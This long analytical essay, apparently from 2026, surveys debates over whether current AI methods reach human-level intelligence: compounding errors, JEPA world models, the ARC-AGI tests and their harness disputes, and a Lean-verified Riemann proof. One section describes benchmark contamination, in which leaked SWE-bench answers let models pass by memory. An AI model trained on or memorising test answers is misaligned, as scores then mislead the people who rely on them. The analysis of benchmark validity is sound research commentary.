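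This is worse than LeCun's formula predicts, because the formula assumes a constant error rate. But the effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. In a separate test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without any written reasoning, could add no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate would be about one in 10,000 steps. The task is artificial, and because the numbers can be added in any order, it does not require 2,176 dependent steps.

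Sinha and colleagues also use LeCun's formula to explain rapid progress. The chance of success falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps, or roughly 0.69/e. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore increases that number from 69 steps to 693, though the gain looks tiny on a short test.

A long chain of dependent steps is possible if the system checks each one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh call of the model and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins with probability

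1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the whole run would succeed about a third of the time. Raising the margin by one vote, to k = 4, would increase that to about 99%. Their system made no errors in over a million steps. However, the researchers had already divided the task into steps, and voting can't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

Ordinary work is harder to divide up this way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 runs by AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools), found that success fell roughly geometrically with task length, as LeCun would expect. Among the three tasks that fed the agents a stream of updates, success fell fastest on a cipher, where one misapplied edit spoils everything after it. Sometimes success falls faster than his formula allows. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) discusses an earlier result in which accuracy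 was 59% on three-digit multiplication and 4% on four-digit multiplication. The number of digit pairs to multiply rises only from 9 to 16, so with a constant error rate per pair, accuracy on four-digit multiplication would be about 39%.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that on longer software tasks, each agent fails at a constant rate for every minute a person would need to do the task. In February 2026, he concluded instead in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. If so, agents are more likely to complete long tasks than the formula implies.

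*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data can't establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose agents have a 50% chance of failing each hour on half of the tasks, and a 5% chance on the other half. The average risk starts at 27.5%. After four hours, most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average has dropped to about 8%, although the risk on each task hasn't changed. Repeated attempts at the same task help to distinguish this effect from a real fall in risk. In data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, Zhao found no evidence that the risk falls within tasks, and some evidence that it rises for five leading models. The analysis relies on assumptions that the data can't verify, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, although Zhao reports having checked it.

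LeCun is right that long tasks are harder, and nobody has shown that agents escape the problem as they go along. But his formula describes any process that continues for many steps without noticing its mistakes, including a person doing long division in their head. The result depends on whether the system can detect and repair errors. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers compared failed runs by an older and a newer model and found that the newer one was much better at adapting after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat it. Agents still struggled when the environment gave them no clear feedback, and compounding errors remain a serious limit in those settings.

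### Can a model learn about the world from text?

LeCun defines intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. This requires a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict how a situation will change, including in response to its own actions. He thinks text prediction can't produce an adequate world model.

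In a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, which The Decoder summarised, LeCun said that predicting tokens works for language because a dictionary is finite. A model can assign a probability to each of 100,000 tokens, but it can't do so for every possible next frame of a video. Even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 10⁴⁷³⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

The number of possible outcomes can't be the whole problem, because even a short passage of text has far too many possible versions to list, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. Video generators such as Google's Genie 3 also produce convincing frames without listing all the alternatives. LeCun's point about wasted effort is stronger. Much of what happens in a scene, such as the exact ripples on a pond, is both unpredictable and unimportant, and a model that has to reproduce every pixel must deal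 with all of it. A model can also produce convincing pictures while representing physics poorly. Transformer reports that agents can use Genie 3's simulated environments for only a few minutes, and can do little in them beyond walking and jumping.

LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts a summary of the missing part of a scene and ignores the details. Trained on video, it works like this:

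1. An encoder E turns the visible part of a clip, x, into a list of numbers, s = E(x), which serves as the summary.
2. A second encoder E′, usually a slowly updated copy of the first, does the same for the hidden part, y, giving s′ = E′(y).
3. A predictor P uses the first summary to estimate the second, giving ŝ = P(s).
4. Training adjusts E and P to reduce the distance between ŝ and s′.

The network could make its predictions perfect but useless by giving every clip the same summary. One way to discourage this is to update the second encoder slowly instead of training it directly to reduce the error.

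For planning, the predictor also needs an action a as input, so that ŝ = P(s, a) is the expected summary of the scene after that action. A person supplies a picture of the goal, g. The program then tries many sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal's summary, E(g). It carries out the first action, looks at the scene again and repeats the search. Because the trial and error happens in the model, the robot can find out that an action would break something without doing it.

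Meta tested this with V-JEPA 2, which it released in June 2025. It pretrained the encoder on over a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Meta reported that robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65–80% of attempts, without any training on that task. This is a good result for so little robot data, but the system is still far from being able to clear a dinner table. The researchers had to provide pictures of the intermediate stages, planning took about 16 seconds per action, and the results were sensitive to the camera's position.

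AMI Labs has shown much less. It raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round in 2026, which shows that investors take LeCun's idea seriously but is little evidence that it works. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says that the project starts with fundamental research and can't release a product in three months, as a typical applied AI startup can, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeCun has given no definite date for a first model, according to The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* reported that new preprints from his circle supported JEPA's training target but found that current models are still brittle.

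Some researchers have looked for world models inside networks that only predict sequences. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It was not given the board or the rules, but the researchers could read the positions of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

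Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024, when they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always gave valid turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained physically impossible roads. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A model trained on random routes recovered a better map than those trained on sensible ones, perhaps because its data covered more of the turns a driver could make. That suggests the training data were part of the problem.

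Vafa's group followed this up in 2025 by training a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict planets' future positions accurately. They then trained it a little more to report the gravitational force on each planet. The formula that best matched its answers was not Newton's law, and it changed with the set of solar systems they tested. Similarly, Kepler could predict orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them.

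These experiments show that accurate prediction sometimes, but not always, produces a usable model of the world. They used small networks trained on one kind of sequence, so it is hard to say what they imply for frontier models, which learn from a vast range of text and images and then practise on tasks. Brown pointed out in his debate with LeCun that language models solve Olympiad mathematics problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers have found internal pathways for calculation that nobody programmed. But text records mathematics more completely than it records other subjects. LeCun's argument is more plausible for physical skills, because people rarely write down details such as how hard to grip a cup.

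### Can machines learn as quickly as people?

After Elon Musk described a machine-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied on 22 November 2026 that there was still no "level-5 autonomous driving". Level 5, the top of the car industry's scale, means that a car can drive itself anywhere a person could. LeCun called such driving "A task that most 17 year olds can learn in 20 hours of practice" (NDTV, 2026). He added that companies have billions of hours of driving data, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

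Another user replied that "the 17 year old had 17 years of training". LeCun's figures support this. In the debate with Brown, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. (The Decoder gives the rate as 20 megabytes a second, but over a four-year-old's roughly 16,000 waking hours that would make 10¹⁵ bytes. A rate of 2 megabytes a second fits the total better.) At the lower rate, a 17-year-old has taken in about 7 × 10¹⁴ bytes, and 20 hours of driving adds only 0.02% to that. Before the first lesson, the teenager can recognise objects, judge distances and guess what a pedestrian is about to do.

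The reply doesn't refute the example, because developers can also give a machine a great deal of prior training. The question is how much practice it needs afterwards. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer. A learner who drives for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 300,000 times as far on real roads.

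Waymo's cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads, according to the company's own analysis of 127 million miles up to September 2025. But the cars operate only in areas the company has prepared for, which makes them level 4. LeCun is right that level 5 does not exist, though cars that are safer than human drivers already carry passengers, as his critics point out. Slow learning is also less of a drawback than it seems, because every car in the fleet benefits from the same training, while each teenager has to learn from scratch.

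Household robots are much further behind, partly because data are scarce. Transformer describes companies paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with head-mounted cameras. Progress so far doesn't clearly favour LeCun's approach. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence built a robot controller, π0.5, on a model pretrained on images and text. After further training that included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing household tasks, it could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though not reliably. So a system built on a language model can learn some physical skills if its developers also train it on physical experience.

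Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, instead objects that language models learn by imitating what people have written. He therefore doesn't think they are the best example of the argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which supporters of scaling often cite. The essay argues that general methods with more computation beat systems built around human knowledge. In a 2025 essay on what they call the era of experience, Sutton and David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, argue that an agent should learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions, over a long life. An agent that experiments can discover things that people don't yet know, which it couldn't learn by imitating them.

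Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, shows how this can work without a teacher. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total future reward it can expect from situation s. After each action it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here α sets the speed of learning, and γ, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The bracket measures how much better or worse things turned out than the agent expected. The agent can therefore learn from every step, even if the final outcome is far off. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system appears to use much the same rule.

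Silver's best evidence is AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned chess from the rules alone and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. Chess suits this method because a computer can simulate it exactly and the result of each game is clear. Learning from experience can also require a lot of it. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. In April 2026 Silver raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to pursue the approach more broadly and has no product yet. Language-model developers already use part of the approach when they train models on tasks that a program can check.

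Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped start the era of scaling, also thinks new ideas are needed. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now back in "the age of research again, just with big computers". Demis Hassabis sees a roughly even chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Both positions fit the more modest reading of the first question, in which current methods need additions but not replacement.

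One likely addition is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after deployment without losing old ones. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. It can take in new information during a conversation, and the software around it can save notes for later, but an employee who relied entirely on notes would never get better at the job. Training the model on each new experience tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

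Recent experiments suggest that this is at least partly fixable. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on older general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training, but by only 11% when they updated just the few memory parameters most specific to the new facts. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported a method that uses a model given a worked example to train a copy that isn't given one. A single model trained this way learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones. Both experiments covered a short series of lessons, which is much easier than years of varied work. But both used transformers, so the architecture doesn't require parameters to stay fixed, even though companies deploy these models that way.

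### How much of this favours JEPA?

V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers. It was trained on a million hours of video, about sixty times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the child understands far more about objects and can do far more with them. Its parameters also stay fixed after training. So the comparison with children counts against neural networks as people now train them, including LeCun's own. If matching children requires a new method, JEPA has not yet provided it.

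Compounding errors affect JEPA as well. When its predictor forecasts several steps ahead, it builds on its own earlier predictions, which become less accurate with every step. The robot limits this error by observing the scene again after each action. A coding agent does much the same when it runs its program and reads the error message.

LeCun's remaining objections are to learning from text alone and to predicting every detail. Developers have partly answered the first by adding images, video and interactive training. Researchers have not settled whether predicting summaries works better than predicting pixels or tokens, but that question concerns how to train a neural network and is not a reason to abandon current methods.

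V-JEPA 2 offers weak evidence for LeCun's view. It trained on a large amount of video and then needed only a few dozen hours of data on the new skill, much as a teenager learns to drive quickly after years of observation. A better test would train JEPA and a generative model of the same size on the same video and compare how much practice each needs to learn a new physical task. If JEPA needed far less across many tasks, LeCun's case would be much stronger. If a system descended from language models learned to drive in an unfamiliar country in 20 hours, or worked for a year and retained what it had learned, that would be strong evidence against him.

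## The ARC-AGI tests of learning something new

How much practice a machine needs to learn something new is hard to measure with cars and robots, because the practice is slow and every company has a different setup. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed an easier method that used small puzzles on coloured grids. His test, now called ARC-AGI-1 (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), has two successors, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, runs all three. Language models at first scored close to zero on each test, although ordinary people could solve the problems. By November 2026 the best models scored close to the maximum on all three.

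### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet set out his distinction between skill and intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can raise a program's score on a test by training it on unlimited examples or, if they know what the test contains, by building knowledge of the task into the program. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into new skills.

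The formal definition uses H(s), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the string s. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest such program when r is available as input. Let S be the shortest program that performs a given task well enough. Three quantities then describe the learner and the task:

- Priors, P, are the share of S that the system contains before it practises: P = [H(S) − H(S | system)] / H(S).
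- Experience, E, is the relevant and new information the system receives in practice, divided by H(S).
- Generalisation difficulty, G, is the share of S that is still missing from the starting system combined with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice: G = H(S | system, practice program) / H(S).

A system's intelligence over a range of tasks is the average, across those tasks, of

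ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E).

Here θ is the skill required and ω is the value placed on the task. The sum covers every course of practice C that brings the system to that skill, with each course weighted by its probability p(C).

Suppose a solution takes 1,000 bits to write down. One learner starts with 200 of them, picks up 300 in practice and works out the other 500, so G/(P + E) = 0.5/0.5 = 1. Another starts with 800, picks up 100 in practice and works out the other 100, which gives 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. They end up equally skilled, but the learner that started with less counts as nine times as intelligent.

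Chollet expected scaling to fail because more parameters and data mostly add to priors and experience, which are in the denominator of his measure of intelligence. He also thought that a system that merely fits the simplest curve to its data can't handle real novelty. By 2024 he considered language models a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

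No program can calculate H for every string, so nobody can apply the formula directly. The ARC tests are a substitute. They are meant to compare people and machines fairly, so they require only knowledge that Chollet believes people are born with: ideas about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or other learned symbols.

Language models don't fit this design. Chollet wrote in 2019 that developers should not use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, and a model trained on much of the internet has far more. A high score therefore shows that the model can solve the puzzles, but not that it learns efficiently in his sense. In an experiment closer to the original idea, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on roughly a thousand puzzles, with the test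 answers hidden. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles but scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The best pretrained models now score 98.5% and 95.8% on the two tests, so a lot of their success probably depends on what they learned beforehand.

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is also open to doubt. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Aguilera Briones objects that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use, and did not present his as the only true one.

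### A puzzle and a game

One puzzle from ARC-AGI-1's public training set includes this pair of grids, where G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

```
Input            Output
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
. . G . . .      . . G . . .
. G . G . .      . G Y G . .
. . G . G .      . . G Y G .
. . . G . .      . . . G . .
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
```

The solver sees several such pairs, then a new input, and has to produce its output grid with every cell correct. This pair fits at least two rules. A black cell might turn yellow when all four of its neighbours are green, or whenever green cells wall it off from the edge. Other pairs in the puzzle have larger enclosed areas, where many of the yellow cells have no green neighbours, so only the second rule fits them all. Most people see this quickly. Memorising the rule would not help a program with the next puzzle, which has a different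 one.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with games. The player gets a grid and some controls but no instructions, and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. A language model receives each frame as text. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played tu93, a game set in a maze, with tools for writing and running code. Astra first worked out how to move and wrote a program to find routes. It then added rules for fighting the guards and a model of the patrols moving through the maze. It used another program to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen, so it could detect when it had the rules wrong. A human player has to make the same discoveries without writing software.

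The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures learning by the number of actions a player needs the first time it plays a game. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)², up to 1. Later levels count for more. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. The score includes only actions that change the game, so thinking does not lower it.

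The paper presents the number of actions as a measure of how much data a player needs, but this number covers only data from inside the game, so it also leaves out the AI's pretraining. Adults bring years of experience to the test too, often including video games, so their action counts don't measure learning alone either.

### How models passed the grid puzzles

Scaling alone did badly, as Chollet had predicted. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and the much more capable GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced results for a preview of OpenAI's o3. The preview scored 75% at $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). For comparison, Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University found in 2024 that the average person solved about 64% of the public evaluation puzzles.

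The main change was the use of reasoning. OpenAI had trained o3 by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought, and in its more expensive setting the model made over a thousand attempts at each puzzle. It could therefore test a rule against the examples and abandon it, whereas GPT-4o had to answer almost immediately. The cost then fell quickly. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at 49 cents per puzzle, about one four-hundredth of o3's cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost by a factor of more than a thousand.

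ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules or apply them differently depending on context. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, and the average tester got about 60% right. In May 2025 the best language models scored 3.0%. o3 had succeeded on ARC-AGI-1 only five months earlier, so solving the older puzzles had evidently not required a general ability to solve puzzles of this type.

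ARC Prize reported that three approaches were making progress by December 2025. The winner of its public contest, which limits how much computation entrants can use, scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that ran Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop scored 54% at about $30 per puzzle. In this loop, the model proposes a solution, tests it on the example pairs and uses the mismatches to revise it. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in a verified test.

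These results mostly support the second reading of "current methods can reach human level", that existing methods can do so with a few additions. Chollet was right that pretraining on more text would not be enough. But the systems that passed his test are language models with reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, so "dead end" was too strong.

### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 0.37%. A revision in April put Opus 4.6 first at 0.50%. Slow play can't explain scores this low, because finishing a level in five times the baseline number of actions still earns 4%. The models left nearly all of the levels unfinished. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*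 reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July, and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump to better reasoning. Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. It solved five games that no model had solved, four of them at or above human level.

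GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September and kept notes in its own compact shorthand. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a list of planned changes to coloured mechanisms, in order. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. But once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A score of 30% therefore probably reflects good play on a minority of levels more than a general need for extra actions.

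ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person scores 100%. The Decoder reported in March that the baseline for each game was the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's September analysis uses a lower baseline, the median number of actions among players who completed the level. Astra's 62.7% may well be above what an average person would get, although it comes from a different, unpublished set of games.

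People still cost less than AI. Astra's best run on the unpublished set cost about $18,800, or at least $170 a game, since the set contains at most 110 games. Human testers cost $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it.

### Does memory outside the model count?

Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ because the two harnesses handle memory differently. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while its Provider Adapter uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its own products.

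The dispute began in July, when OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and brief comments on them, but had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, in which the model summarises earlier material when space runs short. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

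Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguishes software built for the benchmark, which he rules out, from general settings that are open to every customer, which he allows if testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. These are Astra's scores on the unpublished games at four levels of reasoning effort:

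| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. If "none" really switches off private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the difference between 35.2% and 96.7% must come from how the adapter keeps the record of play.

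TNW also admits that it compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

The fairer score for the whole system seems to be 99.9%, because the adapter gives Astra something close to ordinary human memory and contains no information about the games. People don't play under the standard conditions, since the human testers had no notepad but could still remember their thoughts after each move. A person with severe amnesia could be very intelligent and still do badly at these games. There is also a reasonable case for the lower figure. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, lists memory among the abilities that the games would test, and choosing what to write down is part of learning. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI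 should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

Other kinds of outside help can replace a system's own learning. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had done most of the learning. Notes from an earlier player can have the same effect. Agno, a company that sells software for AI agents, reports that a small Gemini model's score on public games rose from 37 to 96 when it received notes written by GPT-5.6. The small model had learned very little by itself. Notes that a system writes during its first attempt at a game are part of its own learning, but a strategy that somebody else supplies is not.

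It is less clear how to count tools. Strands Agents, another software project, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the project's harness, against an official score of 30.16%. If the harness is as general as the project claims, Opus 5 was already able to play far better in July than its official score suggested. But the project is reporting on its own product, and the result needs an independent test on unpublished games.

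Other companies have since caught up. On ARC Prize's list of results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.46% (October 2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 97.72% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 100% (both November). The list does not show which harness was used for each score, but its 99.95% for Astra matches the adapter run, so the later scores may not be comparable with 62.7% either. Cheaper models are far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

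### Leaked answers and faulty questions

A rising score can also mislead if test questions or answers get into a model's training data, which is called contamination, or if the questions are wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, had both problems. It consists of 500 real faults in open-source software. The model edits the code, and automatic checks test whether the repair works.

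In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had checks that reject correct repairs. Those 82 make up 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty checks lower scores and leaked answers raise them. The two faults are worse together, because a model that remembers the original repair can pass a check that would fail a good programmer who solved the problem independently. A higher score may then reflect a better memory for the answers, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

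ARC Prize keeps most of the games unpublished so that models can't memorise the solutions, but developers can still train on similar material. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, had clearly been trained on data in the ARC format. In late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that the model used the standard ARC colours in its reasoning, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

The same suspicion applies to Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder compared its gain on that test with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, where it was statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning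 thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic did. Such training would make the ARC-AGI-3 score weaker evidence that the model can learn something new, though it wouldn't be cheating, since people also get better at puzzles by practising similar ones.

### Has AGI arrived?

In February 2026, before any model could play the ARC-AGI-3 games, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in an essay in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. In their view, general intelligence requires breadth and enough depth across many fields, but not perfection or doing things as people do, and no individual person is good at everything. Their argument is strongest against critics who demand more of machines than of people. But they judge a system by what it can do,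 while Chollet's definition is about how it gained that ability, so evidence that a system meets one standard may not show that it meets the other.

The definition that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in October 2025 usefully shows which abilities a model lacks. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing long-term memories. Astra's success with the adapter doesn't fill that gap, because remembering a game while playing it is much easier than retaining what one learns over months of work. Chollet's formal definition also assumes, for simplicity, that the learner starts afresh on each task, so the ARC tests were never meant to measure continual learning.

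Astra's launch revived the claim that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed it, and ARC Prize does not make the claim either. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra passed by ARC Prize's measure of efficiency, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels with the adapter and maximum reasoning. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is true of few jobs. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks.

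ARC Prize treats its tests as a measure of the gap between AI and AGI. As long as someone can design a new test that ordinary people pass and the best models fail, the models have not matched the human range. This is a sound argument against saying that AGI is here, but it can't show how large the gap is, because the designers look for tasks that models fail. A designer with the opposite aim could find many tasks that people fail. Chollet notes that people are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points but worse than a very simple program at finding the longest.

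How quickly models pass each test is not decisive either. They took five years to pass ARC-AGI-1, about sixteen months to pass ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months to pass ARC-AGI-3. Models may be getting better at learning, or companies may be getting faster at training them for whatever the latest test requires. The most useful scores for telling which are those from a new test's first day, from models whose developers had never seen the format. So far those scores have been close to zero, though the harness accounts for some of the failure on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize is considering open-ended invention for its next test. Matching people on the day it appeared, using only their ordinary memory, would be much better evidence that models can learn generally than scoring 100% on the present games. If they started near zero again and reached the top a few months later, the companies that trained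 them would have done much of the learning.

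## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

ARC Prize's idea of testing open-ended invention bears on an old objection that language models can only recombine their training data and never originate an idea. Mathematics is a good place to examine this objection, because a proof that nobody had found before can't be in the training data, and a computer can confirm that it is correct. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the most striking example so far, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he says he found with the company's model Claude.

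Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by 1 and themselves. A formula predicts roughly how many primes there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the true count can differ from that prediction.

Mathematicians state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which they extend to complex values of s where this sum does not converge. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all of those other points have real part ½. Each one makes the count of primes below x fluctuate around the prediction, and a zero with real part β causes a fluctuation of roughly xᵝ. If every β is ½, the number of primes π(x) satisfies

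|π(x) − ∫₂ˣ dt/ln t| ≤ C·√x·ln x

for some constant C. Below one million, for example, the formula predicts about 78,627 primes, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this gap can't be more than about 550.

Alpöge posted a four-page note instead of a conventional paper, along with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the code's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean FRO (a non-profit that develops the language) and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed, expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

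### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean checks a proof in two stages. A large program called the elaborator translates what the user wrote into a minimal logical language, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the translation step by step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so accepting the result does not require trusting Claude or Anthropic.

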